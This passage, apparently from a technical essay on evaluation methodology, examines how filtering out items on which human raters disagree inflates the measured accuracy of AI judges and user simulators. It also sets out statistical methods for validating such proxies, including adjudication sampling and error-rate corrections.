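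*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that AI and people find the same items hard. The researchers trained five types of neural network to diagnose skin growths from magnified photographs. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed most of the reference diagnoses. All five types failed on the same images more often than chance would explain. The researchers then showed six dermatologists with more than 20 years' experience 190 of these images and 80 that every network had diagnosed correctly.

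| | Images every network got right | Images every network got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' agreement with the reference diagnosis (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Dermatologists' agreement with each other (kappa) | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The dermatologists did little better than chance on the images the networks got wrong, and they disagreed more about those images. An agreement filter would therefore tend to remove images that are hard for both. It would also keep some of these images with wrong labels, because the 0.08 comes only from images on which a majority of the dermatologists chose the same diagnosis.

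The contrast is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary sample, because Cino and colleagues compared images that every network got wrong with images that every network got right. This is much like comparing severe cases with healthy volunteers. Some images were too blurred for anyone to diagnose. If a reference diagnosis was wrong, the networks and the dermatologists would also appear to share a mistake.

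*CulturalRiddles* (2026) found a similar link for language models, although it had no independent ground truth. Two AI judges and two people marked answers to riddles from different cultures. The people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of cases where the AI judges disagreed, but in only about 3% of cases where the AI judges agreed.

Asking the same judge repeatedly may reveal less about where people disagree. Claude 3 Sonnet answered each MNLI item 20 times and was almost as consistent on the most contested items (alpha of 0.93) as on unanimous ones (0.97). A judge's verdicts can vary more when it compares two good answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated 29 such comparisons 50 times with each of two GPT models. Each model gave its less common verdicts more than a fifth of the time on eight of the comparisons, but the study had no human labels to show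 whether people would have been divided too.

None of these studies reports an AI system's accuracy against an independent truth separately for agreed and contested items. Without that figure, MNLI's seven points can't be split between the two causes. The antibody study comes closest, but its researchers selected borderline cases by a laboratory value rather than by human disagreement. The antibody and skin-image results make it likely that easier items account for a real part of the rise in judges' scores, but not necessarily most of it.

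### Simulated customers on easy and hard tasks

A user simulator's errors can also vary with task difficulty and change direction. Seshadri and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with another copy of GPT-4o playing the customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and chose three tasks from each level. People then played the customer in the same 18 tasks, and τ-bench's automatic check again decided whether the assistant had succeeded.

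The simulation underestimated the assistant's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. On the hardest tasks, the assistant never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with participants in the United States. At the difficulty level where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Because these errors partly cancel, average success differed by only about five points (50% in simulation and 45.2% with people), while the typical difference at a single level was 15 points.

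The design exaggerates the gap on the hardest tasks. A simulated success rate of zero can underestimate the true rate but can't overestimate it, and a task on which the assistant succeeds a fifth of the time still has a 33% chance of producing five failures in a row. New simulated runs would probably have produced a few successes. This doesn't explain the results on the moderate tasks, where success was below average with people but above average in simulation. But each level contains only three tasks, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level when the team told the simulated customer to be less polite.

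The errors also depended on who the real customers were. The typical difference at a single level was 11.7 points for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. In a sample of 45 failures of each kind, the assistant alone was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulated customers but 24.5% of those with people, who more often made the mistake themselves.

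*Lost in Simulation* kept all 18 tasks and based its difficulty levels on simulated runs, not on disagreement among people, so it did not test an agreement filter. Its figures still show how much the choice of tasks can affect measured accuracy. Without the hardest level, average success would have been 60% in simulation and about 48% with people, and the simulator's overestimate would have grown from about five points to twelve.

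## Items that have more than one correct answer

Inflation compares the score on the agreed items with the proxy's true accuracy on all items. This requires every contested item to have a true label, but some have none. A developer could argue that dropping those items hides no errors, since a proxy cannot be wrong about a question that has no right answer. Whether this argument holds depends on why people disagreed and what the proxy is for.

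### Three disputed items

Suppose five people check a chatbot's claim that a contract ends in March. Three accept it, but the other two found a clause on page 40 that extends the contract to June. The claim is false whatever the majority thinks, and a proxy that accepts it has made a mistake. Accuracy and inflation keep their usual meanings in this case, but the developers need a better reference label than the majority vote.

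The same five people then decide whether the comment "Only an idiot would vote for this budget" is toxic. Three see ordinary political rudeness and two see an insult to voters, though nobody has overlooked anything. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". More context might show that the comment was a joke between friends, but "toxic" would still be poorly defined.

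If a platform adopted a rule that insults to voters count as toxic, the comment would have a correct label under that rule. But definitions do not always end such disputes. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites one study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve annotators' agreement, and another in which the moderators of a Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts. Without a rule that settles the matter, the proxy has no true accuracy on this comment, and the developer's argument is correct.

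The last item comes from a conversation with a simulated customer. Her instructions say that she wants a refund for a lamp, but not whether she wants it on her card or as store credit. Three of the five people who play her choose the card and two choose credit. Both answers are reasonable, so the simulator can correctly give either. But if it chooses the card in every run, the assistant is never tested with a customer who wants credit, and this fault is visible only over many conversations.

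An agreement filter drops all three items, so the developers lose items that have a true label as well as items that don't. Suppose a proxy is right on 95% of 800 agreed items. Another 200 items are contested. Of these, 100 have a right answer, and the proxy gives it 70% of the time. The other 100 have two equally reasonable labels, and how much the filter inflates the proxy's accuracy depends on how the developers treat them.

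| Treatment of the 100 items with two reasonable labels | Proxy's overall score | Inflation of the reported 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 92.2% | 2.8 points |
| Accept either label | 93.0% | 2.0 points |
| Score against one of two raters who disagreed | 88.0% | 7.0 points |

The reported score is too high under all three treatments because the filter also removed 100 hard items that do have a right answer.

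### Scoring a classifier against individual people

Developers can ask how many people would agree with the proxy's answer on a disputed comment, instead of looking for one correct label. Gordon and colleagues devised a method for this in 2021, for classifiers that flag toxic comments or misinformation. They object to filtering out contested items because users still hold the opinions that the filter hides. They cite a set of 24,000 tweets with an overall agreement score of 92%. In this set, 5% of tweets got a majority verdict of hate speech, but only 1.3% got a unanimous one. Keeping only unanimous tweets would discard about three quarters of those that most annotators considered hateful.

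People also make slips, so a raw count of labels exaggerates how much their opinions differ. The disagreement deconvolution tries to remove the slips. It assumes that each annotator has a "primary label" for each item, which is the one they would give most often if they labelled it many times without remembering their earlier answers. The evidence comes from items that the same person labelled twice. With two possible labels, a person who departs from their primary label with probability p contradicts themselves at the rate

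r = 2p × (1 − p)

because the two answers differ only if exactly one of them is a slip. Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The main data set was 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, with about 100,000 repeated labels. In the group of comments with 55–60% agreement on a label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 18%. Slips make a split look more even than it is, and the correction reverses this:

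share with the opinion = (share of labels − p) / (1 − 2p)

The correction turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35. If a label's share is smaller than p, the method treats every use of that label as a slip. Gordon and colleagues then draw ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and score the classifier against each one.

They report the results as ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has a ROC AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

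Their best-known result, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different classifiers. The best published classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels. An imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority's label scores 0.73 against individual opinions. The team also tested a real classifier both ways. In the table, precision is the share of "toxic" verdicts that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

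| Classifier and reference | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real classifier, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real classifier, individual opinions | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Oracle, majority labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oracle, individual opinions | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The real classifier falls 0.274 short of a perfect ROC AUC when scored against individual opinions, and the oracle falls 0.266 short. On this comparison, 97% of the classifier's shortfall comes from disagreement among people and 3% from its errors. If 35% of people disagree with the majority about a comment, any system that gives everyone the same answer will be wrong for at least 35% of them.

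But the comparison favors the classifier. The oracle outputs only "toxic" or "not toxic", whereas the classifier outputs graded scores, so it can raise its ROC AUC by ranking a comment that nearly everyone finds toxic above one that barely half do. An oracle with graded scores would do better than 0.734, so more of the shortfall would be due to the classifier.

On yes-or-no decisions, the classifier's recall against individual opinions falls to 0.499, about the same as the oracle's. Roughly half of all "toxic" opinions concern comments that most people accept, and a filter can catch those only by overruling the majority. But the classifier's precision against individual opinions is 26 points below the oracle's. That gap comes from the classifier's own errors, which an ordinary test would have found, since its precision was already poor against majority labels.

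The oracle's score depends heavily on the task. It was 99.7% accurate at choosing the intended meaning of a word, so a single reference label loses almost nothing on that task. It was 91.1% accurate at classifying photographs, 79.5% at rating adult content, and 62.6% at rating the credibility of articles.

The 0.734 may be too low, because the method seems to remove only some of the slips. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times, treating each such person's most frequent answer as their real opinion. The correction moved the oracle's ROC AUC only about a third of the way from the uncorrected figure to the one based on these opinions. Another method, which estimates slips by predicting a person's labels from those of similar people, puts the oracle at 0.806.

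The method also allows each person only one right answer. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator might accept either decision on a borderline comment. The proxy then loses credit for an answer that person would have accepted.

### Letting raters mark every reasonable label

To address this problem, Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters mark every label they consider reasonable, and call the marked labels a response set. For the comment about the budget, the possible sets are "toxic" alone, "not toxic" alone, or both. Most rating tasks instead use forced choice, where a rater must select exactly one label.

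Their model links the two kinds of answer. A rater who considers only one label reasonable will choose it. A rater who accepts several has to pick one of them somehow, perhaps by giving the writer the benefit of the doubt. The share of raters who choose label k is therefore

P(choose k) = Σ P(choose k | S) × P(S)

where the sum runs over all response sets S. The probabilities P(choose k | S) describe how raters pick a label when they accept more than one. With two labels, the forced choices supply one independent figure, but there are three unknowns: the shares of two of the response sets and the way undecided raters choose. Forced choices alone therefore cannot reveal what people consider reasonable.

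An invented example shows how this can lead developers to choose the wrong judge. The figures for people are shares of raters, and the figures for judges are shares of each judge's answers over many runs. When forced to pick one label, people who accept both choose "not toxic", whereas judge A chooses "toxic".

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Toxic" when forced to choose | "Toxic" marked as reasonable |
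|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

When raters are forced to choose one label, judge B matches people perfectly and judge A gives the wrong majority label, even though judge A's underlying assessment of the comment matches people's. If a platform hides every comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, judge A will make the right decision and judge B will make the wrong one.

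To compare response sets, the developers take the share of people who mark each label as reasonable, subtract the judge's share, and square the result. The sum of this error over both labels is 0 for judge A and 0.4², or 0.16, for judge B. Guerdan and colleagues recommend averaging this sum over all items.

An agreement filter would not remove the problem, because two of these people would choose the same label 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), which would keep the comment in the agreed subset. If everyone accepted both labels but chose "not toxic" when forced to pick one, the raters would be unanimous, and Judge A would lose a point for an answer that everyone considers reasonable. The filter can therefore remove some indeterminate items, but those that remain can lower a proxy's score on the agreed subset.

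Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or a comment toxic, using 9 commercial language models. Each model answered every item ten times in both formats. For each measure of agreement with people, they selected the judge with the best score, then tested how well it decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated how common a property is. They report that judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

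In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a forced-choice measure for judging the fluency of summaries, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimate.

The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on how often people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. The existing data sets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume this rate. They tried a range of rates taken from the models' own answers. When the assumed rate was below about 20–30%, the best measure that used the full distribution of forced choices did almost as well as response sets. Measures based on a single majority label did worse even at low rates.

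The differences between models, by contrast, have been measured. On fluency, models that had chosen the negative label also accepted the positive one at estimated rates of 10% to 53%, depending on the model. Since models differ from each other this much, at least some of them must differ from people. The extra labelling need not be large, because with response sets for only 100 items, the researchers could correct the forced choices on the rest and select judges that were almost as good.

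### Why a simulated customer should vary

A developer may want a judge that always gives the most popular answer, but a simulator that does this is a poor substitute for a group of customers. Suppose 60% of real customers want the refund for the lamp paid to their card and 40% want store credit. A simulator that always chooses the card matches a randomly chosen customer 60% of the time. One that reproduces the 60–40 split matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the less realistic simulator scores higher on item-by-item agreement.

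This can distort test results considerably. If the assistant handles 90% of card refunds correctly but only 40% of credits, its success rate with real customers is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%, or 70%. With the uniform simulator, it is 90%. The simulator overstates the assistant's success by 20 points, even though every answer the simulator gives is reasonable.

Checking the simulator only on questions where raters agree cannot reveal this fault. If everyone gives the same answer to each of those questions, a uniform simulator, which never varies its answer to a question, can score 100%. With only two raters, some questions on which customers differ will also pass the filter by chance, and these favor the uniform simulator. When two people happen to agree about the lamp, the uniform simulator matches them 69% of the time and the realistic one 54%. The developers of the simulated customer for the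 website builder could have missed the fault for this reason.

Zhou and colleagues measured how far simulated customers differ from real people, which they call the Sim2Real gap. They compared 451 human participants with 31 simulators on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four cover the customer's communication style, how much information they give at a time, how they seek clarification and how they react to errors. The fifth compares the assistant's success with people and with the simulator at five levels of difficulty, and the sixth compares ratings of the assistant. Groups of participants compared with each other scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

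Each behaviour score comes from comparing how often people and the simulator do something:

match = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

The last column below applies this formula to the overall rates for GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
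| Try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for the assistant. Simulated customers supply details early and rarely complain, while a real customer may open with a vague request and later demand to know why the company can't waive the fee. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than with people, but they attribute this to the models' difficulty following the instructions, not to greater realism.

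A simulator can get the success rate nearly right and still behave unlike people. When GPT-4o played the customer, the assistant's success rate differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 points across the difficulty levels, slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. But GPT-4o scored 31.5 for communication style, against 87.4 for people. It might be adequate for estimating average success on these tasks, but not for testing how the assistant handles a curt customer.

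Even this index misses some kinds of uniformity, because it compares average rates. If 15% of messages are polite, every customer could be polite occasionally, or about one in seven could be polite all the time. A simulator could therefore match the average while making all its customers alike. The study's three conversations per task are also too few to estimate how real customers would divide on a single question. If customers split 60–40, three chosen at random would all give the same answer 28% of the time.

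Making simulators more human seems difficult. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models were reliably better simulators only within the GPT series, so general progress in AI may not close the gap.

The human data are also limited, because the participants were mostly English speakers in the United States and were playing a role. Somebody who has really lost money on a cancelled flight may be less patient than a paid participant, and customers elsewhere may behave differently. A developer who wants to reproduce human variation has to decide which people to match.

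### Tasks that do have a right answer

Developers can reply that many tasks have right answers, and that too much attention to disagreement would excuse plain mistakes. For example, a contract ends on a certain date, and a program can check whether an assistant changed the correct order in a database.

A programmed check may measure something other than what customers care about. In the τ-bench study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. Customers cannot see the database, so some of them will have overlooked real errors. But the automatic check only compares the outcome with the expected one, so it cannot distinguish a failed task from a partly completed one, and some tasks may have more than one valid solution. Other auditors have also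 found faults in the benchmark's tasks and checks.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that judges do better on questions with a checkable answer. Three people and five AI judges rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. One of the three rating criteria, "task quality", covered requirements that a rater could verify. The researchers classed the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content), as subjective. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

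| Criterion | People with each other | Judges with each other | Judges with people | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |

On the two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. On task quality, the judges came much closer to people.

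The researchers also left out one of the three people and scored that person and each judge against the average of the other two, so the person's own ratings did not help form the reference. They expressed each correlation as an angle, from 0° for perfect agreement to 90° for none. On task quality, the judges' average angle was 60.7° and the person's was 56.4°, a gap of 4.3°. The gaps were 9.3° for hallucinations and 11.0° for linguistic acceptability.

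Averaging several judges helped more on some criteria than on others. Two judges together did better than a person on task quality, with an angle of 55.5°. All five together still did worse than a person on hallucinations (65.5° against the person's 63.8°) and linguistic acceptability (67.6° against 64.4°). Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall slightly short of the human level on both. These gaps are small, but the comparison with a single person favours the judges, because averaging cancels some of their individual errors.

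The division into objective and subjective criteria is not clear-cut. Raters without time to do research may disagree about whether a response contains invented facts, even though there is often a right answer. The low agreement on hallucinations may therefore reflect difficulty as much as differences of opinion. Because task quality was the only objective criterion in the study, the better result on it could also be due to some other feature of that criterion.

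The paper proposes a measure for telling the two kinds of criterion apart before running any judge. It estimates the number of independent patterns in the three people's ratings, from 1 if they all rate alike to 3 if their ratings are unrelated. This number was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the subjective criteria. But if all pairs of raters have the same correlation r, and their scores vary equally, it equals 3 / (1 + 2r²), which gives 2.1 and 2.4 from the human correlations in the table. The measure is therefore another way of expressing how much people agree, and can't be used to determine why they disagree.

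### Choosing what to compare the proxy with

A better test is whether further evidence could settle the dispute. If it could, the item has a right answer. If not, how to score the proxy depends on whether it only has to give a defensible answer or has to represent how people differ.

| Kind of item | Target | A good proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Further evidence would settle it, such as the date a contract ends | The truth | Gives the right answer, even if most raters missed it |
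| Several labels are defensible and any of them will do, such as whether a summary that omits a minor detail is "complete" | A set of acceptable labels | Gives a label from the set |
| Differences between people are part of what is being measured, such as how customers want a refund | A distribution | Gives each answer about as often as people do |

The right target for an item can depend on how the judgments will be used. A platform with a written rule about insults can score a toxicity judge on whether it applies the rule correctly. A company that wants to know how many readers a comment would offend needs the distribution of opinions. If the platform only wants to avoid indefensible decisions, a set of acceptable labels is enough.

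Response sets are a poor substitute for the truth on factual items. The three people who missed the clause on page 40 would probably mark "March" as reasonable, and a proxy that repeated their mistake would get full credit. Sets also need a cut-off for the share of raters who must accept a label, since a label that only one rater in twenty accepts may be a mistake. If both labels of a yes-or-no item are acceptable, every proxy passes that item, so a test with many such items will make good and bad proxies look alike.

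The distribution of human answers is the hardest target to measure, because it requires either many people's answers to each item or a comparison pooled over many items. It is also the wrong target for a factual question. If 60% of people believe the contract ends in March, an AI judge should not give that answer 60% of the time, although a model simulating the parties to the contract perhaps should.

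Inflation keeps its original meaning for items with a true label. When several labels are acceptable, developers can calculate inflation the same way, using the share of acceptable answers instead of accuracy. For a simulator whose target is a distribution, a more useful quantity is the error in whatever the simulator is used to measure, such as the 20 points by which using the uniform customer overstated the assistant's success.

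## How to validate a proxy without discarding disagreement

Developers usually drop contested items because they have no trustworthy label for them. A more careful rater with better evidence can often supply one, and developers need such labels for only a random sample of items. The procedure below assumes that each item has one right answer. Where several labels are reasonable, the rater can mark every acceptable one (a response set), and developers can count the proxy's acceptable answers instead of its correct ones.

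In the example with easy and hard items, two raters agree on 79% of the items, and the proxy is right on 84.5% of all items. It is right on 86.7% of the items where two raters agree and 93.3% of those where five agree.

### Sampling and first labels

Developers first draw items at random from the material the proxy will handle, such as last month's support conversations. If they pick clear examples by hand instead, they leave out the unclear ones, and no later step can recover them. Random sampling is easy once a product is in use. Before launch, developers have to rely on a pilot, and they should repeat the validation when real users arrive.

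Two people then label every item without seeing each other's labels or the proxy's. The developers can now report the share of items discarded, 21%, and the proxy's score on the rest, 86.7%. If the agreed labels are right, the proxy's overall accuracy is between 68% and 89%. Publishing both figures takes no extra work, because anyone who filters by agreement already has them. The proxy can't yet be usefully scored on the contested items, because any answer matches one of the two raters.

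The sample size depends mainly on how many contested items the developers want. In the example, they would need about 500 items, and so 1,000 labels, to get roughly 100 contested ones.

### Adjudicating both kinds of item

The developers next choose 100 agreed and 100 contested items at random and have adjudicators decide the right answer for each. Adjudicators need some advantage over the first raters, such as more expertise, more time or access to the full log, because otherwise they only add another vote. That advantage makes adjudication the most expensive step per item, so the developers adjudicate only a sample.

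Agreed items need adjudication too, because some of their labels are wrong (6.3% in the example). If a developer adjudicated only the contested items and trusted the agreed labels, the estimated accuracy would be 83.4%, about a point too low. In the version of the example where the hard items mislead both people and the proxy, the same shortcut would give 80.5%, two points above the true 78.5%.

The adjudicators should see the two kinds of item mixed together, without the raters' labels or the proxy's answers. Knowing the proxy's answer can sway them, as the MT-Bench voters' willingness to change their votes suggests. The choice of items also must not depend on whether the proxy disagrees with the raters' label, since that would be discrepant analysis.

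### Recombining the scores

On average, the adjudicated samples would show that the proxy is right on 88.1% of agreed items and 71.1% of contested ones. The developers weight each score by that group's share of the original sample:

accuracy = 0.79 × 0.881 + 0.21 × 0.711 = 0.845

This is the proxy's true accuracy. The unweighted average of the two scores would be 79.6%, because contested items make up half of the adjudicated sample but only a fifth of the material.

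The standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling, is

√(0.79² × 0.881 × 0.119 / 100 + 0.21² × 0.711 × 0.289 / 100) = 0.027

or about 2.7 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from 79% to 90%. The share of contested items is itself an estimate, but with 500 items the uncertainty this adds is negligible.

Developers already know how often the proxy matches the raters' label across all the agreed items. They can therefore use the adjudicated sample just to estimate how far that score is from the proxy's true accuracy on those items, which is 1.4 points in the example. This correction is zero for every item whose agreed label is right, so it varies less between samples than an accuracy score calculated from the adjudicated sample alone. With a large validation set, it reduces the standard error from 2.7 to 2.2 points without requiring more adjudication. Statisticians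 call this a difference estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* identifies it as the estimator behind prediction-powered inference, which combines many less reliable labels with a few good ones.

A latent-class model can serve as a check and requires only an analyst's time. The analyst should fit several versions, including some in which the same items are difficult for both the raters and the proxy, and report the full range of results. In the example, the version with independent errors estimates the proxy's accuracy at 88.0%, but versions that fit the same votes equally well give estimates as low as 78.5%. The adjudicated interval is about as wide, but adjudicating 400 items of each kind would narrow it to 82–87%. Labelling more items with the same two raters would leave the models' range unchanged. The analyst can also enter the adjudicated answers into the models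 as known labels, which should narrow that range.

User simulators can be validated with the same sampling and weighting, but the score is the gap between the assistant's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. Suppose real customers all behave alike on 80% of tasks, and on these the assistant succeeds 75% of the time with people and 77% with the simulator. On the other 20%, customers behave differently from one another, and the assistant succeeds 45% of the time with people and 75% with the simulator. The simulator overstates success by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30, or 7.6 points, but a developer who tested only the first group would report 2 points. Measuring the second group takes several people per task, so it costs more than getting a second opinion on a label.

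### Where to spend the adjudications

Splitting adjudications equally between agreed and contested items does not give the most precise estimate of overall accuracy. The table compares four ways to allocate the 200 adjudications in the example.

| Design | Agreed, contested | Standard error, overall accuracy | Standard error, contested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring the groups | about 158, 42 | 2.6 points | 7.0 points |
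| In proportion to the groups | 158, 42 | 2.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Most precise overall | 146, 54 | 2.5 points | 6.2 points |
| Equal split | 100, 100 | 2.7 points | 4.5 points |

The equal split gives up very little overall precision and measures the contested items much better. It suits developers who want to know whether the proxy does worse on those items. Someone who needs only the overall figure could ignore the groups and adjudicate 200 random items.

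Grouping saves more work when it nearly separates the proxy's right answers from its wrong ones. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, using language models that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. They grouped items by the model's grade, because the models made more mistakes with some grades than with others. They then sampled items one at a time, in proportion to each group's size, and compared the model's grade with a person's. They stopped sampling when the margin of error fell to 0.05.

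The table shows how many human labels this took. Robust 2004, DL 2019 and DL 2020 are standard collections of queries and documents. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's grade and the person's.

| Collection and model | Measure | Labels, simple random sampling | Labels, grouped by the model's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 2004, Llama 3.1 8B | Mean absolute error | 1,045 | 246 |
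| DL 2020, Qwen3 30B | Mean absolute error | 1,175 | 642 |
| DL 2019, Mistral 7B | Mean absolute error | 1,016 | 794 |
| Robust 2004, Mistral 7B | Cohen's kappa | 1,298 | 1,782 |

The largest saving, 86%, came from also using the probability that the model assigned to its grade. But for kappa on Robust 2004, grouping increased the amount of annotation needed with all three models. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to very uneven group sizes, since the models had labeled more than 85% of the documents irrelevant. The estimates were also worse there. Qwen3's true kappa was 0.211, but the grouped samples averaged 0.130, well outside the intended margin, while simple random sampling gave 0.217.

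This method treats one person's grade as the truth, so by itself it measures agreement with that person. Developers can combine it with adjudication by splitting the agreed and contested items by the proxy's label, positive or negative, and sampling from each of the four groups. Using the proxy's label to choose items is safe here because the adjudicators don't see it, every group is sampled, and the weights correct for any oversampling. Sampling by the proxy's label is particularly useful when positive items are rare. If a fifth of items are positive, 200 adjudications split equally between agreed and contested items, without regard to that label, include only about 40 positives, and the standard error of the proxy's sensitivity is about six points.

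### How an inflated validation spreads

Developers often validate a judge once and then use its error rates to correct everything it measures. If θ is the true share of positive items, the share that the judge labels positive is

raw rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first part covers the positive items it recognises and the second the negative items it wrongly labels positive. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends for AI judges:

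corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies break a rule, and the judge is right 84.5% of the time on both kinds of reply. It flags 0.2 × 0.845 + 0.8 × 0.155, or 29.3%, of the replies. With the true error rate of 15.5%, the correction gives (0.293 − 0.155) / 0.69, or 20%. If the developers measure the error rate only on items where five raters were unanimous, they get 6.7%, and the corrected estimate is (0.293 − 0.067) / 0.866, or 26.1%. If they use items where two raters agreed, the error rate is 13.3% and the estimate is (0.293 − 0.133) / 0.734, or 21.8%.

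| True rate | Raw rate | Corrected with 93.3% (five raters unanimous) | Corrected with 86.7% (two raters agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 26.1% | 21.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 70.7% | 73.9% | 78.2% |

When validation overstates a proxy's accuracy, the correction is too small and the estimate stays too close to 50%. The distortion is greatest for rare problems, so a chatbot that breaks the rule in 5% of replies appears to break it nearly three times as often. Differences between systems also appear smaller than they are. If a new version reduces violations from 20% to 10%, the correction based on unanimous items shows a fall of only eight points.

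The paper's confidence interval does not account for this, because it covers only sampling error. If the developers used 500 unanimous positive items, 500 unanimous negative ones and 10,000 new replies, the 95% interval would run from about 24% to 28% and exclude the true 20%. Adding more unanimous items would narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

The correction still works when the labelled set and the new material have different shares of positive items. In the paper's simulations it stayed unbiased under such a shift, while three other estimators did not. But it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, and an agreement filter changes them whenever the items that are hard for the raters are also hard for the judge. The paper assumes that people do not disagree or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements, and it leaves models of human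 disagreement to future work. An extension of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates the error rates separately for different kinds of response, such as short and long ones, corrects each group and averages the results. The same method could help with differences in difficulty, but only if developers can sort new responses by something they can observe without asking people.

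Inflation can also mislead developers about whether to use a judge at all. They could spend the same human labels on measuring the chatbot directly. For a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of item, with accuracy q, the paper shows that the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone only if the true rate lies within

½ ± √(½ − 1 / (4 × (2q − 1)²))

This range is empty unless q is at least 85.4%. The judge in the example has a q of 84.5%, so it never beats the human labels used to calibrate it. With the inflated figure of 93.3%, the range would be 9% to 91%, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the judge was the better choice for a rate near 20%. None of the seven judges that the paper tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

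### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The correction uses sensitivity and specificity separately, and they can be very different. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

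The table applies these rates to feedback of which 7.5% is invalid. The first row uses the round figures of 96% and 25%.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 91% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% | 69% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50% |

A judge that accepts all feedback without reading it has the highest accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught the most bad feedback, has the lowest. A developer who wants to find invalid feedback would prefer the opposite ranking. Later models may be less lenient, but when bad outputs are rare, any judge could be too lenient and still have high accuracy.

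An agreement filter can make this harder to see. It removes more items from the class that people recognise less reliably, as with thickening on the chest X-rays. If a validation set starts with few invalid items, the filter may leave almost none for estimating specificity.

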